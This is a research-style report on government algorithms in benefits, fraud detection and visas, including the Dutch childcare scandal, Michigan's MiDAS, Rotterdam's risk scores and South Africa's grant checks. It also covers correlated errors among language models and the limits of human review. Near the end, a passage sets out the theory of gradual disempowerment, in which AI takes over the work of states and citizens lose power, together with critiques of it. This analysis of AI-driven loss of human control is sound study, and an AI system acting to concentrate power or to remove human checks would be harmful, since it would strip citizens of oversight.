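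It is harder to say how many of these removals the debts caused, because poverty, illness and conflict at home also lead to removals, and debt can make all of them worse. The justice inspectorate studied 20 affected families in 2023 and found that the scandal had contributed to child protection measures in 17 of them. The study shows how debt can contribute to a removal, but not how many children would otherwise have stayed at home, because every family in it had already come into contact with child protection. Statistics Netherlands had tried to answer this wider question with population data, but it withdrew its disputed conclusion in January 2023, according to a footnote in answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

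In March 2025, a government commission led by Mariëtte Hamer went further, concluding that the wrongful debts had played a large part in the removals, according to the legal news site Advocatie (2025). The commission also believed the removals would probably not have happened if someone had contained the effects of the scandal sooner, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025). The Child Protection Board, which advises the courts on removals, stressed that all the families it had examined had serious and complex problems. The same family could have had such problems and also been harmed by the debts. The evidence supports the conclusion that the debts contributed substantially to the removals, but it does not allow a reliable count of how many they caused.

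Parents and children have asked for a review of each file, which would at least settle individual cases. By September 2026 the government had not agreed to this. It does plan to apologise to the children in January 2027, according to Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026).

### Compensation that outlasted the scandal

Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average by the end of 2025 was about €40,400. The formula adds 25% of the amount the parent lost and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. More than 26,000 parents received only the minimum, while 1,864 were awarded over €90,000. By the end of 2025, the operation had cost about €6.9 billion, and the government expects the total to reach up to €11.6 billion.

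Parents with greater losses, such as a house or a business, can claim more. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 claims in all. The committee that originally assessed the claims would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish, so the government is moving parents to faster routes. It aims to make every parent an offer by the end of 2027.

That target is already in doubt. Four in five claimants choose a foundation that listens to their story before it estimates the damage. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation settles about 300 claims a month and would have to settle at least 675 to meet it. About 8,700 objections to earlier decisions were also still open at the end of 2025. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that fining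 the government for late decisions no longer made it decide faster. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that a bill sent to parliament in October would clarify the steps and deadlines for support.

Some parents have gone to court instead. One family from Nijverdal won a ruling in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully. An independent examination has since linked the parents' and children's psychological problems to the scandal. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that their lawyer calls this the first such finding in a civil case.

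### How much was the model to blame?

Amnesty International did more than anyone to draw attention to the model, and called for a ban on racist algorithms in its press release. Its *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) is more measured and describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal, which seems about right.

The model helps explain which families officials checked and why so many of them were poor or foreign, but it explains much less about how many families got into trouble. Staff told the AP that officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores. If that happened every month for the model's six and a half years, officials would have received roughly 8,000 applications, many of which must have been settled without a debt. The benefits service said instead that officials checked nearly every application that scored above 0.8, so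 the real figure may be higher. But the model cannot account for debts from before 2013, such as Leysner's, or for the parents whom the fraud team pursued because of their nursery.

When a check found small gaps in a parent's paperwork, the all-or-nothing rule turned them into huge debts, and judges who might have stopped this approved it for years. The 2020 inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. But the rule was the same for every parent, so it can't explain why the burden fell so heavily on some groups.

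A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, asked how the fight against fraud had become what its chairman, Michiel van Nispen (2024), called a ruthless hunt. It concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all been blind to people and to the law. Political pressure connects these failures to the algorithm. After the Bulgarian fraud, MPs and ministers wanted results, and the benefits service responded with both a fraud team and a model that treated foreign nationality as a risk, which built a suspicion people already held into the software.

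The model was still at fault, and a proper bias test in 2013 might have spared many foreign and low-income parents an unnecessary check. The test would not have helped a parent like Mara once an official had opened her file, because she would still have owed €10,500 for a missing €200 receipt. According to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the AP, which now also coordinates the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands, warned in its annual report for 2023 that government agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms. It found that very little had changed since a parliamentary inquiry concluded that algorithms had played a key part in the scandal.

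## Do similar failures occur in other countries?

Agencies in Michigan, Rotterdam and South Africa also relied on decision tools without checking them properly, and people lost money or came under suspicion as a result. The complaint about Canada's visa triage is instead that applicants cannot find out how it works, and there is little evidence that it gets cases wrong.

### Michigan: fraud findings without an official

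In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. According to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024), unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% in the recession, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010.

For almost two years, Michigan's MiDAS software automatically determined that people had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the software's conclusions and that it had added large fines automatically. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the Detroit Free Press obtained records that point to a major fault in importing data, so that MiDAS often accused people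 without all the information it needed.

Appeals might have corrected many of these mistakes. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people MiDAS accused, and they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Journalists usually give MiDAS an error rate of 93%, which probably does not apply to everyone it accused. The state has acknowledged about 40,000 accusations, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) put the number of people wrongly accused at more than 20,000. Since 20,000 is 93% of about 21,500, the rate seems to describe only around half of the accusations. The auditor's similar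 figure of 92% is the share of appealed fraud findings that were not upheld, and innocent people are more likely to appeal. Even if all the remaining accusations were correct, about half of the people MiDAS accused had done nothing wrong.

One woman near Detroit declared bankruptcy. An electrician told Bridge Michigan that his wife cried just before Christmas when the state demanded $13,000 from him. Bridge Michigan also reported that in 2019 a new governor put Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants who had helped expose the problem, in charge of the agency.

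By then the agency had moved away from full automation, reassigned its director and agreed to review the fraud cases as part of a federal lawsuit settlement. Compensation took much longer. Victims sued in state court in 2015, and the state fought the claim until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive damages. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. Michigan Public (2022) noted that the settlement left out many of the people wrongly accused, because it covers only those from whom the state first took money after a cut-off date in March 2015. About 8,100 people qualified, for an average of roughly $2,500 each before legal fees.

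The agency kept MiDAS but brought officials back. Between January 2020 and December 2022 it recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed nearly all of them after a manual review, according to a state audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. The agency was therefore able to have people review very large numbers of referrals, although the audit figures don't show how careful those reviews were.

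### Fraud scores in Rotterdam and France

In the Dutch city of Rotterdam, officials investigated each case themselves but used a model to select the people they investigated. From 2017 to 2021, the model ranked some 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of fraud, and each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model, its code and the data behind it, so outsiders know far more about this tool than about most others.

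The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture and trained it on people it had already investigated. The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine questions, such as "Is your gender female?", and assigns them a number based on the answers. Each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the software combines the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The model could use 315 pieces of information, including age, neighbourhood, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. The city's records of past "fraud" also included honest mistakes, so the model learned to detect both.

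Rotterdam's model was not very good at identifying people on welfare who had broken a rule. The city's own evaluation found that it did only 1.5 times as well as random selection, whereas the British model for benefit advances does about three times as well. If 20 of every 100 people on welfare had broken a rule, 30 of every 100 people Rotterdam's model picked would have done so, and the other 70 would be investigated despite having broken none. Some investigations involved only paperwork, but in others inspectors visited people's homes and reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

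The model's code included a test of whether it flagged too many people of one gender, age group, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed to Lighthouse that it had not used this test. The city said it suspended the model because similar internal checks had found bias it could not remove, but it ran those checks only after scoring people for years.

Lighthouse ran its own tests. To see whether gender itself affected the scores, the journalists made two copies of the same data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the results. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch each raised a person's score. The tests are strong evidence of which people the model was more likely to flag. They are weaker evidence of how often the model was wrong, because the city would not release data on whether the people it flagged had broken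 the rules. The journalists also had to use the training data, which does not represent everyone on welfare in Rotterdam.

Rotterdam could have found some of this without testing. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that reading the list of inputs would have been enough, since it included language courses and several facts about motherhood and former partners. The city's own auditors had also identified fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to discrimination. Rotterdam paused the model in mid-2021 and, according to van Schie and colleagues, gave up risk scoring after Lighthouse published its findings in 2023.

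France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a similar score on a much larger scale. It calculates about 13 million scores a month from data on 32 million people, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement from a lawyers' association that is suing the agency. CNAF (2025) defends the model in the minutes of an ethics committee meeting on the grounds that it excludes gender and nationality. That answers a charge of direct discrimination, but the model can still affect groups unequally through the other personal data it uses. An internal study recognised such effects in 2025, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement from the digital rights group leading the lawsuit. CNAF switched to a new model in January 2026 and published its code. The claimants expected the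 Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to hear the case in spring 2026, but there seems to have been no ruling by December.

### South Africa: refusals by bank balance

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with no other support. The government introduced it in May 2020 and estimated that 18.3 million people needed it. New regulations in April 2022 required everyone to apply online and often made the computer's answer final, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

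The software looks for income in applicants' bank accounts and in government databases. One test was whether an applicant had received any deposit. Suppose Sipho, who has no work, receives R800 from his sister to pay for their mother's medicine. The software counts the R800 as his income and refuses him the grant. An official could have cleared this up by asking about the payment, but no official was involved in the process. *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) argues that without human review the checks cannot capture how people in informal work live.

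The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Wrongful refusals by the software may explain only part of that drop, since some people may have had an income and others may have been unable to apply online. The two groups that took the government to court, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, give a more direct measure of the errors. They say that the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that the agency rejects 99% of appeals, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. The 99% figure alone could mean that nearly all the refusals were correct, but if the 33% figure is even roughly right, the appeals are failing to correct many errors.

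In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. In Gaffley's reading, the judgment requires close monitoring of automated decisions but does not make them unlawful in themselves.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. One judge questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, the Treasury warned that obeying the High Court could cost up to R139 billion a year. Yet paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion a year, so the Treasury must also have allowed for a larger grant or more recipients. Better checks alone would cost much less. The judges reserved their decision.

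### Canada: published documents and puzzled applicants

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how officers handle them. The department has been more open about this tool than the agencies in Michigan or South Africa were about theirs. It published an impact assessment, as federal rules require, and a review by the National Research Council, a government science body.

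Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Applicants could not tell how the department had reached its decisions, so they compared their cases and tried to work out the criteria together. The published documents were little help. The assessment is a questionnaire of mostly fixed-choice questions that produces an impact level from I to IV. A regulator can use that level to decide how many safeguards a tool needs, but it doesn't explain why a particular person's application has been waiting for months. Das and colleagues also found that the assessment did not properly account for the harm caused by waiting.

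Reddit is a poor guide to how common these problems are, because people with a quick approval have less reason to post. Applicants also cannot know which tool affected them. Much of the public controversy concerns Chinook, a separate program that has condensed applications for officers since 2018. Immigration lawyers complain that officers rely on the condensed version and send generic refusals that ignore the applicant's evidence. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and makes no decisions. None of this shows that the triage tool sorts people wrongly, but if it did, applicants would struggle to notice and outsiders would need data from the department to find out.

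### How the cases compare

| | Kind of tool | Did an official review each case? | Who found the fault? | Time until officials or a court confirmed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Automated fraud findings | Not until August 2015 | Claimants' advocates, state auditor, journalists | Over two years | Case reviews, $20 million for some victims |
| Rotterdam | Trained model, risk score | Yes, once the model had flagged someone | The city and its auditors, then journalists | About four years | City paused the model, then gave it up |
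| France | Trained model, risk score | Yes, once selected for a check | Campaigners, internal study | About seven years, on the campaigners' account | New model, lawsuit undecided |
| South Africa | Automated income checks | Often not | Campaigners | Nearly three years | Regulations ruled invalid, appeal undecided |
| Canada | Sorting by risk | Yes, after sorting | No proven fault; applicants and lawyers complain of secrecy | Not applicable | None so far |

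Case review would probably have prevented many of the false accusations in Michigan and the wrong refusals in South Africa, because an official could have spotted missing data or asked about a deposit. It did not prevent the unequal flagging in Rotterdam, because investigators saw only the people the model had picked. Rotterdam is the only one of these places where the agency stopped a tool because of its own checks. Elsewhere, correcting the failures depended largely on people outside the agency, who often had to go through the courts, which is one reason the remedies came so late.

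### How far such a list can be trusted

These cases are well known because something went wrong. Journalists rarely investigate a tool that works, and nobody sues over one. The AI Incident Database is designed to collect cases of harm. Van Schie and colleagues list eight discriminatory systems in Dutch government, seven of which ran for at least six years, and they say the list is partial. We can't work out from it how often Dutch tools discriminate without knowing how many are in use. Eight discriminatory systems would be a serious problem across government if it used 100 tools, but might reflect a few bad projects if it used 2,000.

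The record leaves out failures as well as successes. Lighthouse asked dozens of cities for access to their models, and only Rotterdam gave it in full. Rotterdam's model may be famous because the city was unusually open, and worse models may be running in cities that refused. People who lose a small payment, or who never learn that software was involved, are also unlikely to complain. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2026), found that social security bodies had been late in telling people about their use of algorithms, and that some still gave incomplete information.

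A proper count would follow every tool a government had introduced to see whether it worked, failed or was quietly dropped. No such count seems to exist, and most governments could not produce one today because, as the OECD found, few keep an algorithm register or measure the effects of their AI use. Canada's published assessments would give researchers a list to start from, but officials write them before a tool is in use, so they record expected effects rather than actual ones.

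The cases are still good evidence of how tools fail, because courts, auditors and journalists have traced several of the failures step by step, but they are much weaker evidence of how often tools fail. They also can't prove that a missing check explains why one tool failed and another did not, since many tools that work well may lack the same check.

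## Which social consequences can be predicted?

An agency can predict a good deal about what a particular decision tool will do, even though nobody knows how often such tools fail. It can calculate some consequences before the tool runs, such as how many honest people the tool will flag. It can expect others, such as people giving up on claiming, without knowing how many will do so, but a few consequences have surprised even researchers.

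### What an agency can calculate beforehand

To estimate what share of its fraud flags will be false positives, an agency needs three figures: how common fraud is, how much of it the model catches, and what share of honest claims the model wrongly flags. When fraud is rare, even a model with low error rates can flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 of the 990,000 honest ones, so 69% of the claims it flags are honest.

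The same model gives very different results when fraud is rarer or more common:

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 17% |

Below a fraud rate of about 2.2%, this model flags more innocent people than guilty ones. If 1% of claims are fraudulent and the agency wants only one in ten flagged people to be innocent, it needs a model that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest claims, a twentieth of this model's rate. Agencies rarely know the true fraud rate, but they can do this calculation for several plausible rates.

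The agency can use the same figures to calculate how many staff it needs. If a proper review takes an hour, 28,800 flagged claims will occupy about 18 full-time officials for a year. If the agency assigns only six, it limits each review to twenty minutes, perhaps without realizing it.

#### One shared mistake or many separate ones

Officials make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one. Suppose 50,000 claims depend on a confusing rule, and 100 officials handle 500 each. If each official has a 10% chance of misreading the rule, about ten will misread it and wrongly refuse about 5,000 people between them.

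If one program handles all the claims instead, and its programmer has the same 10% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 5,000 wrong refusals, but the actual number will be either zero or 50,000. If the programmer does misread the rule, people who reapply will get the same wrong answer. Under the old system, they would probably reach an official who understood the rule, and officials who disagreed with each other might notice the problem.

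*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends shared algorithms, arguing that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm. This advantage depends on someone checking for discrimination. The paper also points out that if all employers use the same hiring algorithm, just as many people find work, because the number of jobs hasn't changed. This reasoning applies to scarce goods such as social housing, but not to most benefits. An agency owes those to everyone who qualifies, so wrongly refusing one person does not free up a place for someone else.

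#### Ranking people for scarce help

When agencies can't help everyone, they often rank people by need and work down the list. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that the gap between groups can widen as the budget shrinks, even if the ranking has no errors.

In a hypothetical city, 100 people have high housing needs, 80 of them older and 20 younger. Another 100 have lower needs, 20 of them older and 80 younger. With 150 homes, the city can house everyone with high needs and half of those with lower needs, which is 90% of the older people and 60% of the younger ones. With 100 homes, it houses 80% of the older people and 20% of the younger ones. The drop from 150 homes to 100 makes older people four times as likely as younger people to get a home, up from one and a half times, even though the algorithm stays the same.

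The city could instead reserve half the homes for each category. Both age groups would then have a 50% chance, but half of the people with high needs would get nothing. Officials can calculate both outcomes before they choose, so they can't fairly call either an unexpected side effect.

### Effects with a known direction and an unknown size

#### Models that shape their own data

An agency creates a feedback loop when it retrains a model on checks that the model prompted, as the Dutch benefits service did. The new version can preserve or worsen any imbalance in those checks.

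In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 10,000 claims and a 5% fraud rate. Officials check 600 claims in the north and 200 in the south, and find 30 and 10 frauds. If the agency treats every unchecked claim as honest, the north appears to have three times as much fraud. The agency therefore assigns all of next year's 800 checks to the north. Officials find 40 frauds there and none in the south, because they no longer check claims in the south.

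The agency could break this loop by checking some claims at random, as the Dutch service also did. The size of the effect depends on how an agency chooses its checks and records the results, and outsiders usually can't see either.

A model can also become less accurate after training because people's lives change, a problem engineers call *drift*. A model might learn that having three employers is suspicious because few honest claimants had three when it was trained. If casual work then spreads, the model will flag more honest people. If the share it wrongly flags rises from 2% to 4%, the number of innocent people flagged in the first example rises from 19,800 to 39,600.

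The Dutch model offers indirect evidence of this problem. According to the finance ministry, nationality became less useful for predicting errors, so a model unchanged since 2013 would have kept penalising foreigners based on a weakening pattern. Any agency can expect some drift, but it has to keep measuring accuracy to know when it has begun.

#### People who stop claiming

The best measurements of people dropping out come from Indiana. In 2007 the state hired IBM to run its welfare services, and the company replaced face-to-face help from caseworkers with online forms and call centres. Callers had long waits, and the new system left less room for mistakes. It had reached two-thirds of the state's counties when Indiana halted the rollout in 2009.

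*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared those counties with the rest, using records of nearly 3 million recipients. After a year, automation had cut enrolment in food assistance by 15%, in cash aid for families by 24% and in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, by 4%. Some of those who left may have been ineligible, but the people who dropped out at renewal tended to be needier, with lower incomes, less education and more disabilities. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere.

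People in Indiana dropped out because claiming had become harder. Fear of the agency may also keep people from claiming, but the evidence is mixed. Simonse, van Dillen and colleagues (2024), in *Waarom laten mensen toeslagen liggen?*, surveyed 715 Dutch people entitled to help with their health insurance and found no link between failing to claim and fear of having to repay the money. Yet in 31 street interviews with people on low incomes, this fear was the most common reason for not claiming benefits. Many of those interviewed had already had to repay a benefit, so fear may deter people with bad experiences without showing up in a broader survey.

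National figures don't show whether the Dutch childcare scandal deterred people from claiming benefits. The share of eligible households that did not claim rent benefit rose from 10% to 12% between 2018 and 2021, while the scandal was unfolding, but Gemeente.nu's *CPB ruim 1 miljard aan toeslagen onbenut* reports that this was probably because more people had become eligible. *Onbenut recht* (Verberk, Hofland and colleagues, 2025) found that some eligible people go without these benefits year after year, so an agency that scares claimants away may not get them back soon.

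#### Distrust that spreads to other services

When one agency's algorithm fails, people expect other agencies' algorithms to fail too. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023). In one, American parents read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had miscalculated most family benefits. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person in their own state was to make such mistakes. The average was 5.2 for the algorithm and 4.2 for the person. Those who had read about the algorithm were also less willing to apply for the benefit.

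People seem to react this way because they think of algorithms as more alike than human officials are. In another of the experiments, the effect disappeared when participants were told that a human oversaw the algorithm. This suggests that oversight could protect an agency's reputation, but it doesn't show that the overseer would catch any errors. Participants also reported only what they would do, after reading a short text, so the experiments can't predict how many real claimants a scandal would drive away.

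Even good results can have mixed effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,200 people in Britain read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. When the text described the benefits of AI, trust in government rose from 3.2 to 3.7 out of 7, but people also felt more strongly that they were losing control. When it added a risk, such as the state becoming unable to manage without AI, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.1 to 5.4. Some of that reaction is unsurprising, since the participants had just read about the danger.

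#### What claimants want and what others assume they want

A general opinion poll is a limited way for a government to predict how people will react to a tool, because most respondents don't claim benefits. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many extra wrongful refusals they would accept for a faster decision.

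In a representative American sample, people on average accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals in exchange for waiting one week less. In a British sample, about half of whom were on Universal Credit, people accepted 5 points. In both countries, claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by almost 6 points on a 100-point scale. In an experiment where Americans chose between AI systems, claimants cared about wrongful refusals roughly as much as other people did but put only about half as much weight on speed, which may explain their reluctance.

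The researchers also asked each group to guess the other's answers, and in Britain they paid people for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed almost correctly. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by about 4 points, and those who knew a claimant or had once claimed other benefits did no better. Telling people they could appeal to a human did not significantly change their preferences.

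These gaps are modest, and many claimants would accept a tool that was fast and accurate enough. But an official who has never claimed a benefit is likely to overestimate how much automation claimants want. Asking claimants directly would be an easy way to avoid that mistake.

#### Officials who lose their skills

Officials who stop deciding ordinary cases get less practice, and recruits may never learn how to decide them. Wuttke and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for a government to take work back from a tool that performs badly. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues similarly that, for employers in general, an organisation's work can look healthy while the training and human review behind it decline.

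The argument is plausible, but neither paper measures a loss of skill among officials. Michigan's unemployment agency resumed human review of fraud cases within two years of automating them, so the damage isn't always permanent. But after such a short time, some experienced staff were probably still there. After twenty years, an agency might have nobody left who had ever decided a claim without the tool.

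### Surprises

One predictable consequence is that agencies that buy from the same supplier will share its mistakes. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that few organisations can afford to build their own systems, and gives the example of US federal agencies that use the same service to screen job applicants. Sharing data can have a similar effect. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that when decision-makers train their models on the same data, the same people are more likely to be turned down by all of them.

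Using language models from several suppliers prevents shared errors less well than many people assumed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

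The researchers then simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. An agency that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get much less than an independent check.

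Some of this overlap may arise only because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models will often fail together on such questions, so how much agreement counts as "excess" depends on what one expects from independent models. The reason for the agreement makes little difference to someone whom every system refuses, but it matters to an agency choosing a second supplier. The agency would have to test both models on its own cases to learn whether their mistakes differ.

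Attempts to fix a known problem can also have unexpected results. Amsterdam, for example, adjusted a fraud model to remove a bias, then found a bias in the opposite direction when it tried the model out before relying on it. A calculation on old data would not have revealed the new bias.

### How often had someone given warning?

Most of the serious harm in the best documented cases was foreseeable. In four of six failures, someone had identified the danger before the tool was introduced or while it was in use. Government lawyers had doubted the legality of Robodebt's averaging before the scheme began. The Dutch deputy ombudsman had asked about nationality in 2013, and Rotterdam's auditors had identified fluency in Dutch as a risky input.

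Indiana's officials could have learned from a failure in Texas. Wu and Meyer note that Texas hired the consulting firm Accenture in 2005 to computerise decisions about children's health insurance. A rollout in two counties wrongly ended thousands of people's cover, and Texas cancelled the contract in 2007, the same year Indiana handed its welfare services to IBM. It is unclear whether Indiana's officials had studied the Texas case.

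In Michigan and South Africa, the recorded complaints seem to have begun only after the software started accusing or refusing people. Even there, a trial on a few hundred old claims would probably have shown that data was missing in Michigan and that family gifts were wrongly counted as income in South Africa.

Lawyers and auditors may have raised similar doubts about many projects that turned out to be harmless, so the figure of four out of six doesn't measure how reliable warnings are. The warnings also tended to identify a fault without predicting its scale. Nobody seems to have expected in 2013 that the childcare affair would help to bring down a government. But an agency can investigate a specific warning without knowing how large the harm will be. Where it can't calculate the effects, it can at least start small. Texas found its problem in two counties, while Indiana extended its system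 to most of the state.

### Could governments stop needing their citizens?

The most far-reaching prediction is that replacing officials with software would weaken a check on the state, because software does not resist new instructions. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to run offices, collect taxes and enforce decisions, and those people can object, delay or refuse. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that this resistance is a useful check even on elected leaders.

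The theory of *gradual disempowerment* extends this argument to everyone. Governments have reason to look after citizens partly because citizens do the work that produces tax revenue. If AI did most of that work, and most of the government's own work, leaders could neglect the public with few consequences for themselves. Elections might continue but matter less. This could happen without anyone seizing power, as each agency and company kept choosing the cheaper option.

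The cases so far give this argument only partial support. Human officials were a weak check, since Robodebt's managers ignored staff who objected and Dutch officials applied a ruinous rule by hand for years. However, the objections in Robodebt left a written record, which later helped victims win more compensation. A fully automated department might have left no such record.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the theory, agrees that states could lose their reason to serve most citizens. But it argues that power would then pass to a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital, rather than being lost by all humans. Those few people could ask AI for honest advice and would find it fairly easy to coordinate. The notes guess that humans are roughly a tenth as likely to all lose power while AI systems do what people want as they are to face extreme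 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. Whether a few people keep power or everyone loses it may not matter much to someone on benefits, because in either case the government would no longer depend on people like them.

The notes also argue that a slow process gives people time to respond, and that everyone could have a personal AI to represent their political interests. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks such representatives would help only slightly, because states and corporations also pursue their own goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues more simply that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is probably the best reason to doubt the theory, but it applies less to asylum seekers and visa applicants,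 who are subject to these tools and usually cannot vote.

No government is close to running without officials. The US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But this count doesn't measure how many people who might have objected to an order have been replaced.

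## Can an official reviewing each case catch the errors?

An official who reviews each case can catch some of a tool's errors, mainly by using facts the tool lacks. Reviewers without such facts often introduce at least as many mistakes as they correct. Yet many governments treat case review as a central protection against faulty tools.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. They contain three kinds of requirement, and Green objects to each.

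| What the policy requires | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decision made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An agency can comply by having someone approve every result without thought |
| An official who is free to depart from the tool | 14 | People tend to overrule good results and accept bad ones |
| "Meaningful" human review | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

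The best-known "solely automated" rule is in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Green argues that such a rule may encourage agencies to add a token reviewer, because almost any human involvement exempts a decision from the rule. European and British regulators have tried to close this gap by advising that a reviewer who rubber-stamps results does not count as human involvement.

### A weak check that makes bad tools acceptable

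Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require, and that the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt bad tools.

To support the first charge, he argues that agencies usually adopt such tools because the tools predict better than staff do, yet they then ask the same staff to find the tools' mistakes. Finding those mistakes is harder than making a prediction, since the reviewer has to judge both the case and the tool.

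To support the charge that review legitimises bad tools, Green cites a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The ruling allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the tool's errors and biases, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this reasoning defeats itself, because using the score is pointless if it changes no sentences, and the court's concerns about its quality still apply if it changes some. In his view, a government that does not trust a tool without a reviewer should improve the tool or stop using it.

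*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a more recent case, in which a public algorithm register describes a tool called Avola as only supporting caseworkers, who have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may believe that Avola simply applies the law and see no reason to question it.

The reviewer can also end up taking the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who has little control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails, which protects the people who designed it or chose to use it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

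Green's example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the police investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy" and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet he had put the system's error rate at 96%, and his department had chosen to use it. The detective should have checked the match, but punishing him did not address the department's decision to give him such a tool. The overworked official who refused Ines's housing claim could be in the same position.

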